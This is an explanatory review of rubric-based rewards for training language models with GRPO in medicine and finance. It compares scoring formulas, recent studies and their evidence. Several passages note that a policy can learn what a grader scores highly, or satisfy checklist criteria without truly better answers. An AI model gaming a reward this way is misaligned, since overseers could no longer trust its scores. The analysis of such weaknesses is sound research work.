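Suppose a rubric has k criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ, and let cᵢ be 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. The points are the sum of wᵢcᵢ. *PRBench* takes its scoring rule from HealthBench, which divides the points by the largest total an answer could reach:

score = (sum of wᵢcᵢ) / (sum of the positive weights).

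The formula that Gunjal and colleagues give for training has a different denominator:

reward = (sum of wᵢcᵢ) / (sum of all the weights).

The two differ only when a rubric has penalties, which are negative weights. A rubric for the feverish child might give 5 points for naming the warning signs, 3 for a dose within the range and 2 for advice on fluids, and subtract 4 for recommending aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. The positive weights add up to 10, and all the weights add up to 6. The last column of the table shows a third rule, which *PRBench* uses to compare categories of criteria. It shifts the scale so that the worst possible answer gets 0 and the best gets 1.

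| Reply | Points | HealthBench's rule (points / 10) | All weights (points / 6) | Shifted scale ((points + 4) / 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything useful, no aspirin | 10 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Everything useful, plus aspirin | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Right dose only, plus aspirin | −1 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.21 |
| Nothing useful, no aspirin | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Recommending aspirin lowers the score by 0.40 under HealthBench's rule, by 0.67 when all the weights are in the denominator, and by 0.29 on the shifted scale. The second rule gives 1.00 to a complete reply that also contains dangerous advice, so a developer who reads 1.00 as full marks would be misled.

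In GRPO the choice often makes no difference. All three rules multiply the points by a positive constant, and the shifted scale also adds a constant, so the advantages within a group are the same. The choice does matter if the developer caps rewards at 1, because division by all the weights then gives the safe reply and the aspirin reply the same reward, and the penalty disappears. It also matters in Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation. There, division by all the weights would give a prompt with large penalties in its rubric more influence on training than HealthBench's rule would.

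Dividing by the sum of all the weights can also reverse the ranking of replies. If the penalty for aspirin were 12, the weights would add up to −2. The safe and complete reply would get 10 / −2 = −5, and the same reply with aspirin would get −2 / −2 = +1, so training would favour the reply that recommends aspirin. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by wording pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and giving them positive weights. Changing the aspirin criterion to "does not recommend aspirin", worth 4 points, gives the shifted scale in the table.

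A criterion's wording has to match the sign of its weight. In a published example from a medical dataset, about correcting a patient's acidosis, the pitfall is "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection, with a weight of −1. An answer that leaves out the risks meets this criterion. If a program gave the criterion the positive weight meant for well-worded pitfalls, the answer would earn points for the omission.

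Adding up points also lets an answer make up for harm with good features, whatever denominator is used. The complete reply with aspirin has 6 points, while a safe reply that gets the dose and the fluids right but forgets the warning signs has 5. The penalty would have to be more than 8 to rank the aspirin reply below every safe reply with anything useful in it. An expert who writes −4 next to "recommends aspirin" may not realise that a reply can make this mistake and still rank above a safe one.

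### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics can serve as a training reward as well as a marking scheme. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts, sampling 16 answers to each, and trained a second copy on a similar number of science prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

Experts contributed only indirectly to this main experiment. Few rubrics written by clinicians exist, so a language model wrote one for each prompt, using a reference answer in place of an expert. The medical rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

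The researchers turned these rubrics into rewards in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the grader marks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results, weighting essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric along with the answer and gives one rating from 1 to 10. They compared both methods with a direct rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a rating against the reference answer, and a list of four generic criteria used for every prompt.

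In the conference version of the paper, the best rubric method achieved relative gains over direct rating of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Scale Labs' summary page for the work, *Rubrics as Rewards*, still gives an earlier figure of 28 per cent, measured on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The generic list did worse than rubrics written for the prompt because it missed what each question required. This is some evidence that the benefit comes from the rubrics' specific content rather than from simply having a checklist.

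GPT-4o-mini also did the final HealthBench grading, so part of the 31 per cent gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly, though the direct-rating baseline had the same advantage. The much smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond can't have come about this way, because that benchmark has an answer key.

*ClinAlign* (2026), which proposes another way to learn from clinicians' preferences, raises a different objection, that the medical prompts are mainly exam-style questions and that real-world physician expertise plays no part in the evaluation. The acidosis example fits this description. It gives the patient's weight and blood values and asks for a dose of bicarbonate, and one of the essential criteria is the reference answer's figure of about 150 milliequivalents.

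A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues partly answers this objection and is the most directly relevant to experts' own criteria. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric rewards used implicit aggregation.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
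| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with a grader that saw the physicians' criteria produced a policy that scored 10.9 points higher than the one trained on direct ratings, a large effect for a change in the grader's instructions. Giving the grader only a reference answer improved the score by 7.8 points, so the physicians' criteria added just 3.1 points beyond that. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, although the difference is 0.3 points and the table gives no margins of error.

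The final scores also come from HealthBench's rubrics. A policy trained to satisfy lists of criteria should do well on a test made of such lists, even if a doctor would notice little improvement in its answers. This affects the comparison between the three kinds of rubric less, because all three train the policy to satisfy such lists. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the trained policy scored 34.2 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the physicians' rubrics.

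The weights mattered surprisingly little. In a separate set of runs, the full machine-written rubric scored 37.2 per cent. The score stayed at 37.2 without the pitfalls, rose to 38.8 without the labels of importance, and fell to 34.9 when the researchers kept only the essential criteria. Wide coverage therefore seems to help more than careful weighting, at least when the grader judges the answer as a whole and can infer which criteria are important. If the reward is an explicit weighted sum, the grader cannot correct for a bad weight. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because writing good ones requires anticipating the policy's mistakes, which takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

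Rubrics also made the results depend less on the choice of grader. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four graders, and the rubric beat direct rating with each one. The improvement was 4.7 points for the smallest, Qwen-7B, but only 0.1 for Qwen-14B. This fits the argument about dividing the labour, since a weak grader gains most when someone else decides what to look for. However, there is only one result at each size, and the pattern is not very regular.

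### A rubric from a hundred graded examples

Writing a rubric for every prompt is still a lot of work. Researchers at Vanguard, an American investment company, instead used one rubric for the whole task in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026). In their system, a small model rewrites a user's question as a search query, a search engine returns passages, and another model answers from them. Training changes only the rewriting model. Judging a rewrite requires knowledge of the field, because a client and a fund document may use different words for the same thing.

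The process starts with about 100 pairs of a question and its rewrite. The researchers chose pairs that vary in whether the rewrite changed or copied the question and whether searching with it found the answer. For each rewrite, an expert gives the retrieved passages a label of 0, 1 or 2 for how well they answer the question. The expert then explains the label by scoring the rewrite itself, also from 0 to 2, on four points: whether it keeps the user's intent, includes the important names and terms, is specific enough, and is a clean query.

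These four points become the criteria in the instructions to an automatic grader, with a description of what earns 0, 1 and 2. The weights are 0.35 for intent, 0.25 for names and terms, 0.25 for specificity and 0.15 for form. The rubric score is

R_expert = sum of (weight × mark / 2).

A rewrite that gets 2 for intent, 1 for names, 1 for specificity and 2 for form scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75.

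Before any training, Bansal and colleagues compare the grader's scores with the experts' labels. The scores have to separate strong rewrites from weak ones and rank them in the order the experts preferred. They describe these labels as held out, but also say that the examples in the grader's instructions came from the 100 labels. If the same labels were used for both, the check would be easier to pass than it should be. Bansal and colleagues don't report how often the grader and the experts agreed.

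The last step is GRPO, with eight rewrites per question and a reward that mixes the rubric with a measure of whether the search worked:

R = a × R_retrieval + (1 − a) × R_expert,

where a is 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55. R_retrieval looks for passages that contain the known answer to the question and gives more credit the higher they rank. A program then reduces this score if the rewrite drops words or names from the question or contains stray text.

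An automatic reward saves experts a great deal of time. The training set has about 79,000 questions, so with eight rewrites each, a single pass requires about 632,000 scores. At five minutes per score, experts would need more than 52,000 hours. Grading 100 pairs at the same speed takes a little over eight hours.

### Why an all-or-nothing reward wastes so many groups

Bansal and colleagues had a second reason for wanting a graded reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, a GRPO group gives no signal if all its answers succeed or all of them fail, and the chance of this is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that one answer succeeds, and G the number of answers in the group. If the answers are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

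chance of no signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸. The first term is negligible and the second is 0.43, so 43 per cent of such groups are wasted. The figure is under 1 per cent at p = 0.5 and 43 per cent again at p = 0.9, where most answers succeed. Larger groups reduce the waste. With the 64 answers per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, it would be about 0.1 per cent at p = 0.1, but generating that many answers takes eight times as much computing.

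A graded reward can separate answers that an all-or-nothing reward scores the same. Suppose the right passage comes seventh in the search results for one rewrite and outside the top ten for the others. A reward given only for reaching the top three is 0 for all of them. Vanguard's retrieval score gives the rewrite that finds the passage in seventh place about 0.16 before any deductions, so training can push the policy toward it.

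The problem was worse in practice than in the example. When the researchers sampled eight rewrites per question from the untrained model, the binary reward varied within only 6.5 per cent of the groups. They also report that all eight rewrites failed in 18.3 per cent of groups. If the two figures describe comparable groups, every rewrite succeeded in about three-quarters of them, so most of the groups without variation came from easy questions rather than the hard ones in the paper's explanation. The full graded reward varied within about 44 per cent of the groups, so more than half still gave the model nothing to learn from.

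A difference within the group is also no guarantee of a useful lesson, as the results of the training show.

### What the expert rubric added

The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters under each reward and tested it on about 9,000 questions. Recall@3 is the percentage of questions for which the answer appears in the top three passages.

| Method | Recall@3 | Groups with differing rewards |
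|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91 | – |
| Rewriting by a prompted model, no training | 67.90 | – |
| Binary reward | 67.96 | 6.5% |
| Stepped retrieval reward | 68.54 | 17.5% |
| Graded retrieval reward only | 71.94 | 41.4% |
| Retrieval plus expert rubric, a = 0.85 | 74.00 | 44.6% |
| Retrieval plus expert rubric, a = 0.70 | 73.62 | 43.9% |
| Retrieval plus expert rubric, a = 0.55 | 73.92 | 44.1% |

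Rewriting the questions without training made the search 4 points worse, and the binary reward recovered almost none of that loss. The graded retrieval reward brought the model back to the score the original questions would have given. The model may have learned to do little more than copy them, since a plain copy loses nothing for dropped words. The rubric raised the model 2.09 points above that score. It increased the share of groups with differing rewards only from 41.4 to at most 44.6 per cent, so the gain must have come mainly from what the criteria favoured. Bansal and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and this is the best evidence in the paper that the content of the rubric matters.

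The headline gain of "up to 6%" is the difference in percentage points between 74.00 and the binary reward's 67.96. This comparison is flattering, because a company could get 71.91 by switching the rewriting off. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the software replaced groups that had no differences with new ones in the graded-reward runs but not in the binary run. Comparing the graded reward with and without the rubric avoids this problem.

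Each result comes from a single training run, so a second run with a different random start might give a different figure. The difference of 2.09 points is about 190 of the 9,000 test questions, too many to attribute to the choice of questions. The three versions with different values of a all beat the original question by at least 1.7 points, which is some reassurance. Two models not used in the training also rated the final answers higher when the reward included the rubric, by about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain also held when models trained with ten passages were tested with three. They lost at most 0.42 points with the rubric and 2.96 without it.

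The experiment is weakest as evidence about finance, because it used Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions, rather than Vanguard's documents or its clients' queries. The rubric was also general. None of its four criteria requires financial knowledge, and Bansal and colleagues say that a company in a specialised field would replace them with its own experts' criteria. The experiment shows that a rubric built from a few graded examples can improve a search model, but the paper has no data on whether 100 examples would be enough to capture what a pensions specialist knows.

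The retrieval part of the reward also depends on reference answers, since the program searches the passages for them. The paper presents its method as needing no reference answer for each question, but that is true only of the rubric. A company without reference answers would have to drop or replace the retrieval part, which had more than half the weight in all the successful runs.

### Judgement that experts can't put into words

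Some of what experts know is hard to write down. An emergency doctor may sense from the way a parent describes a child that something is wrong, and a litigator may see that an argument will annoy a judge before they can explain why. If much of their skill is like this, a rubric captures only the part that is easy to express, and training a model on the rubric improves only that part.

The project by Shah and colleagues gives some support to this worry, since nearly half of its clinicians' rubrics failed to separate the best note from the worst. Some of those failures may be due to the grader. But the task was about as easy as it could be, with two known answers and a clear preference between them. Pitfalls are even harder to write, because the expert has to describe mistakes that the policy has not made yet.

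Proponents can reply that experts don't have to state rules in the abstract. In Vanguard's process, experts judge actual examples first and then explain their judgements, which is how senior professionals usually teach junior ones. The explanations may be incomplete, but comparing the rubric with the experts' labels should reveal important omissions, which the researchers can then correct. Bansal and colleagues also recommend having experts grade new examples periodically, in case the rubric stops fitting the model's output.

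In GRPO, a rubric only has to put the answers to one prompt in roughly the right order, which is easier than the expert's task. A criterion such as "names the warning signs" can do this even if it leaves out most of what makes a reply good, provided that replies that name the warning signs tend to be better in other ways too. That assumption is reasonable for the answers a model gives before training, but it becomes less safe as the policy learns to meet the criterion without improving the rest of the reply.

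Implicit aggregation is another solution, because the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, which can reflect qualities that are not on the list. It gave the best results overall in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who found that fixed weights could be brittle. But it loses much of what made rubrics attractive, because a rating of 7 out of 10 can't be traced to a criterion, and the grader rather than the expert makes the unwritten part of the judgement.

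This objection is hard to settle with the tests used so far. HealthBench scores answers by written criteria, so it can't detect a quality that physicians recognise but did not write down. The models that rated Vanguard's answers had no rubric, but they were not experts and the questions were not specialised. In a better test, doctors or lawyers would see pairs of answers, one from a policy trained on rubrics and one from a policy trained on direct ratings, and choose without a rubric which they would rather send to a patient or a client.

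## Letting models write the criteria

Clinicians working with Shah and colleagues spent 919 hours over five months writing and testing rubrics, or 17.7 minutes for each one that passed. At $100 an hour, each of those cost about $29.50. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for the same cases for about two cents each. Rubrics for a training set of 10,000 prompts would cost $295,000 if clinicians wrote them and $200 if the model did.

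Many researchers therefore have a model write the criteria and use experts, if at all, to check a sample. *Rubricon* (2026), whose method drafts rubrics automatically and then refines them, warns that a model simply asked for a rubric can leave out relevant points or include generic criteria that don't fit the task. Most methods give the model something to work from, such as a good answer, a document, or two answers of different quality.

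### Writing from answers and documents

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains rubrics for about 110,000 questions, 27 per cent of them medical. A model first drafts a rubric from a question, a sample answer and a list of rules for good criteria. Other models draft their own, and a further step merges the drafts and removes duplicates. Finally, a model uses two of the best available answers to add harder criteria, so that strong answers don't all get full marks. None of these steps requires an expert. The medical rubrics have more than 30 criteria on average.

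The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from each stage. With rubrics from a single request to GPT-5.1, it scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the sample answer and rules raised the score to 63.8, merging rubrics raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. The model scored 22.8 before this training, so the simplest rubrics produced nearly nine-tenths of the total improvement. Much of that gain may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since it had no earlier instruction training.

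People and the larger automatic graders agreed well when they checked answers against 940 of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.80. This agreement shows that graders can apply the criteria, but not that a physician would have chosen them.

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) starts from documents, so it doesn't need existing questions either. One model reads a web page or PDF and writes a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric together. Another model checks that the question makes sense without the document, that the answer is faithful to it, and that the rubric covers the main requirements. The resulting dataset has 101,847 examples, including about 14,000 in medicine and health and 12,400 in commerce and economics, but no separate category for law.

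The medical results do not favour the method. The researchers trained a small model on the same questions with four different rewards:

| Reward | HealthBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written for the question | 41.5 | 52.7 |
| Direct rating, no rubric | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| One generic rubric for all questions | 46.0 | 51.8 |
| Comparison with the reference answer | 50.1 | 46.3 |

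The question-specific rubrics had the best average, largely because they did well on a test of following explicit instructions about things like format and length. On HealthBench they came last, nearly 9 points behind the reference answers. The same model had written both from the same documents, so the documents must have contained useful medical material that the rubrics didn't turn into a good reward. Gunjal and colleagues had found the opposite, that generic criteria did worse than specific ones.

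In one published example, the rubric gives 10 points for identifying the herpes virus HSV-1 and subtracts 10 for leaving out the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine. The source document may well have stressed that distinction, but a physician might not consider it as important as naming the virus.

A source document can also help the grader score answers. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. During training, the grader receives the source passage but the policy does not. The researchers suggest that patient charts could serve the same purpose in medicine, and statutes in law.

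Bhattarai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model rose from 26.1 to 71.7 per cent on rubrics it had not trained on, while a version trained to imitate reference answers reached 41.8 per cent. The same grader supplied the training reward and the final score, and the researchers had not yet compared it with human judgement. The model also improved on GPQA Main, a four-option multiple-choice science test with an answer key, from 25.2 per cent, about the level of guessing, to 33.9 per cent. These results come from a single training run. The researchers say their method is not the right tool when criteria are difficult to specify without experts, which rules out a good deal of clinical and legal work.

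### Working out criteria from better and worse answers

An expert who can't say in advance what makes a good brief may still know which of two briefs is better. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model two answers, tells it which one was preferred, and asks it to write a rubric of criteria that explain the choice. Some criteria are "hard rules" taken from the prompt, such as a length limit, and others are "principles", such as sound reasoning. The same model then uses the rubric to compare the two answers. If it doesn't pick the preferred answer, the researchers discard the rubric.

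This filter is weak with only one pair of answers. A useless rubric would pass half the time by chance, and the model had been shown which answer was preferred before it wrote the rubric. The rubrics that pass become training data for two small models, one that writes criteria from the question alone and one that uses the criteria to compare answers.

In principle, the method needs only an expert's choice between answers. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues made such choices in about a ninth of the time Shah's clinicians took per rubric, though the tasks were very different. But in the medical part of *OpenRubrics*, open models wrote the answers and two existing reward models ranked them, so the criteria explain the reward models' preferences, not a doctor's.

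The benefit for training was small. Using the resulting grader to choose between answers raised a policy's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while two other reward models raised it to 22.5 and 22.7.

Other projects reuse criteria that experts have already written. Health-SCORE, described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, groups experts' criteria into a library and selects the relevant ones for each new question. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves material from related questions to help a model write a new rubric. It also reports that human rubrics written for the particular question identified the good answer better than coarser ones did, so reuse may lose some precision.

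The survey also includes the clearest finance example, IPO Finance Agent, a benchmark that tests models on vetting companies before they sell shares to the public. Models draft and repeatedly refine the criteria, and experts review the final version. This is close to the division of labour that supporters propose, though the benchmark is not used to train models.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

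A fixed rubric can stop being useful as the policy improves. Once every answer to the question about the feverish child names the warning signs, that criterion no longer distinguishes between them. *EvoRubrics* (2026) adds that a rubric can be too strict at the start, when every answer fails. Several projects therefore revise the criteria during training.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the name, uses one model both to answer questions and to write criteria. For each question, the model writes eight answers, reads them, and proposes four sets of additional criteria. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant, and a separate grader applies the rest to the answers.

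The model receives a reward for writing criteria as well as for answering. The reward for criteria is higher when more of them pass the check, when they distinguish between the eight answers, and when the scores from one set of criteria correlate with those from the other sets. The system keeps up to ten useful criteria per question for later rounds and drops those that every answer satisfies. A basic rubric stays fixed throughout.

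The table shows results, averaged over three runs, on HealthBench and LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark. The final scoring used a model from a different family than the training grader.

| Method | HealthBench, 8B model | HealthBench, 14B model | LLMEval-Med, 8B model | LLMEval-Med, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 34.2 | 37.9 | 49.3 | 55.9 |
| Fixed model-written rubrics | 38.9 | 44.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |
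| Rubrics revised by a separate, untrained writer | 39.5 | 44.4 | 51.7 | 58.0 |
| EvoRubric | 45.1 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 59.2 |

Revising the rubrics hardly helped unless the writer was also trained. The untrained writer did no better than fixed rubrics in three of the four columns. EvoRubric's lead on HealthBench with the smaller model is much larger than the variation between runs. Its lead on LLMEval-Med is less than a point, about the same as that variation, so three runs aren't enough to establish it.

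*EvoLM* (2026) trains its rubric writer and policy in alternating phases, using pairs of the policy's recent answers to update the writer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports an average gain of 2.0 points over fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. These systems can keep a rubric informative without consulting experts again, but a criterion that separates the answers may not matter to a doctor.

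### Clinicians' rubrics and a model's on 823 encounters

The most direct comparison between experts' criteria and a model's comes from Shah and colleagues. Each of their 823 clinical encounters had two rubrics by different clinicians and one by o3, which saw the transcript and the patient's chart. Seven versions of the team's documentation tool each wrote ten notes per encounter. An automatic grader scored every note against all three rubrics, so the study compares the criteria rather than human and machine graders.

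For each encounter, the researchers compared the order in which two rubrics ranked the ten notes. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Ten notes make 45 pairs. If two rubrics order 36 pairs the same way and 9 the opposite way, tau is (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Ranking agreement matters for GRPO too, although GRPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

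| Version of the tool | Median note score | Tau, clinician with clinician | Tau, clinician with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four experiments, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the model's. In the last three, they agreed with the model's as much as with each other, or slightly more. By this measure, a model's rubric costing two cents could now replace a clinician's as well as another clinician's rubric could.

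But the notes had also improved, and their scores had bunched near the maximum. In each of the last three experiments, at least a quarter of the scores were 100 per cent. Small differences in scoring can reverse the order of two nearly equal notes, and a rubric that gives both 100 per cent doesn't rank them. Agreement between clinicians' rubrics therefore fell even though the rubrics hadn't changed.

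Averaging the figures in the table shows roughly how large the effect is. Tau between clinicians fell by about 0.12, from 0.53 to 0.41, while tau between clinician and model rose by 0.06, from 0.38 to 0.44. About two-thirds of the model's improvement relative to clinicians therefore came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Ignoring ties, the number of pairs, out of 45, that two clinicians' rubrics ordered the same way fell from about 34 to 32, while the number for a clinician's rubric and the model's rose from about 31 to 32.

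Bunching can't easily explain the rise of 0.06, because it should have lowered the model's agreement too. Shah and colleagues attribute the rise to better model-written rubrics. This seems doubtful, because they describe only 823 of these rubrics, one per case, and apparently used the same set in every experiment. If so, only the notes changed. The rise is also modest, since the last experiment's 0.42 was lower than the third's 0.44.

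Another possible explanation is how the rubrics were made. Clinicians wrote theirs after seeing several notes, to separate the best from the worst. Once the tool stopped making the mistakes in those notes, their criteria may have become less useful. The model wrote its criteria from the encounter without seeing any notes, so they may have stayed useful for longer. The published figures can't confirm this explanation.

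The task also suited the model, because a documentation rubric is used to check whether a note records what happened, and the model had the transcript. Shah and colleagues did not test whether a model can write criteria for choosing a treatment. Every rubric also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, which would raise agreement between any two rubrics. Canvas Medical, which makes the documentation tool, paid for the work.

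### Graders that agree with each other but not with people

If a laboratory has no expert labels, it might use disagreement among automatic graders to find badly written criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five models from three companies. They split each rubric into separate clauses and found the ones the graders disagreed on most. An editing model then rewrote these clauses using the graders' explanations but no human labels. As a control, the same model edited an equal number of other clauses chosen at random.

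They measured agreement among the graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of graders. They used human labels only to evaluate the result.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among graders | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
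| USR (general conversation) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, the graders clearly agreed more with each other, but not detectably more with the experts. Editing the random clauses had almost no effect on the graders' agreement, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. The rise on USR was smaller than 0.05, the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance for a meaningful effect. The apparent fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after they corrected for testing nine comparisons.

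The main finding therefore rests on one non-medical dataset. The HealthBench test was also weak, because the edits affected only 5 of the 34 criteria and 15 per cent of the items. Still, there was no sign in any of the three datasets that clarifying the disputed clauses brought graders closer to human judgements.

Suppose five graders disagree on whether "get help if she seems worse" counts as naming the warning signs. If an editor changes the criterion to require at least three specific signs, the graders will agree. But the physicians may have been content with two, and the editor can't learn that from the graders' disagreement. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

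The same problem could affect EvoRubric, which rewards criteria partly for agreeing with the same model's other attempts. Its gains on HealthBench suggest that this can work, but four attempts by one model are likely to share its mistakes.

### What the model doesn't know

The main worry about all these methods is that a model can put into a rubric only what it has already learned. If it hasn't learned that a drug is dangerous for a certain group of patients, its rubric won't include a criterion about that danger, and training on the rubric won't teach the policy to warn about it.

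A model can still improve by training on its own criteria. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.7 points on HealthBench from fixed rubrics it had written before training. The best 14-billion-parameter model from Li, Zhao and colleagues scored 69.3, above the 67.2 they list for GPT-5. A typical answer evidently leaves out some of what a model has learned, and training with a checklist can make the model use more of it. However, HealthBench also scores answers against checklists, which favours this kind of training.

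These results don't show what happens when the model writing the criteria has missing or incorrect information, and incorrect information may do more harm. If the model uses a paracetamol range of 15 to 20 milligrams per kilogram when the formulary allows 10 to 15, its criterion for the 14-kilogram child will accept doses from 210 to 280 milligrams and reject almost every correct dose. Five graders could agree perfectly when applying this criterion, and the policy would still learn to recommend doses that are too high.

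Having many criteria doesn't solve this. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if a grader's errors on different criteria are independent and equally variable, splitting the score among M equally weighted criteria divides the variance of the score's error by M. With unequal weights, M is replaced by (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). For weights of 5, 3 and 2, that is 100 / 38, or about 2.6. But a false belief about dosing could appear in several criteria, and averaging wouldn't remove the resulting error.

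Checking a reliable document would correct the dose, which is a good reason to write rubrics from guidelines, statutes or accounting standards. Someone still has to choose the right document and notice when it is out of date, and some expertise isn't in any document.

Supporters can reply that experts can correct criteria they didn't write. A doctor who would need 15 minutes to write a rubric might spot a wrong dose in seconds. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Shah's clinicians could start with a rubric filled in from the case, but the study did not compare this with writing one from scratch.

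Checking the criteria may also be less reliable than it sounds. The physicians who reviewed the draft criteria for *JHealthBench-L* rarely raised the same objection. Reviewers are also more likely to notice an incorrect criterion than a missing one, because nothing in the draft shows what was left out.

Another limit of checking a sample is that it estimates how many rubrics are bad without identifying the bad ones outside the sample. If an expert reads 300 randomly chosen rubrics and finds no serious error, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent have a serious error the expert would recognise. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours and costs $5,000 at $100 an hour. But if 15 of the 300 are bad, a set of 10,000 probably contains about 500 bad rubrics, and the expert has identified only 15 of them.

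Experts could find omissions in a rubric more easily if they judged answers before seeing it. Each expert would choose the better of two answers, and the laboratory would check whether the rubric gives that answer the higher score. If it doesn't, the expert can explain what the rubric missed. Shah and colleagues tested clinicians' rubrics in a similar way, but did not test the model's rubrics like this.

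## Learning the reward from experts' own answers and comparisons

A program can learn the reward from experts' choices between two answers, or from their ordinary work, without anybody writing a rubric. Hospitals have doctors' replies to patients, law firms have memos, and investment companies have analysts' reports. Supporters favor this approach because experts can't put everything they know into a rubric.

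Choices are also cheap to collect. In the study by Yang and colleagues, each one cost about $3.20 of a lawyer's time at $100 an hour, roughly a ninth of the cost of a clinician's rubric. The real saving is smaller, because a rubric can score any number of answers while a choice compares only two. Using work already on file costs even less, although somebody has to remove the confidential details.

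### Matching an answer to the expert's

The simplest method is to reward the policy when its answer matches the expert's. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tried this on exam questions in many subjects. They took 638,000 university-level multiple-choice questions that subject experts wrote in Chinese, removed the wrong options, and kept the correct one as the reference answer. Medicine, law and economics are among the most common subjects. Only 45.4 per cent of the questions have a single number or term as the answer, so a simple rule can't check most of them.

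The grader is a model with 7 billion parameters. It reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. It was trained on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times its size, and none from experts. The verdicts covered four answers to each of 40,000 questions. A policy partway through its own training wrote these answers, so they varied in quality and format.

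Su and colleagues used the verdicts in two ways. The binary reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The soft reward uses the probability that the grader assigns to its verdict:

soft reward = P(yes) if the verdict is yes, and 1 − P(no) if the verdict is no.

If the grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the binary reward is 1 and the soft reward is 0.8. If it gives "no" a probability of 0.7, the binary reward is 0 and the soft reward is 0.3. The soft reward can separate a clear match from a doubtful one. But it measures the grader's confidence, not the quality of the answer, so an answer that is half right could still get a reward close to 0 or 1.

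The table shows the percentage of test questions that the trained policies answered correctly. The columns are three reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program looks for the reference answer in the text | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| 72B grader, binary | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B grader, soft | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| 7B grader, binary | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
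| 7B grader, soft | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

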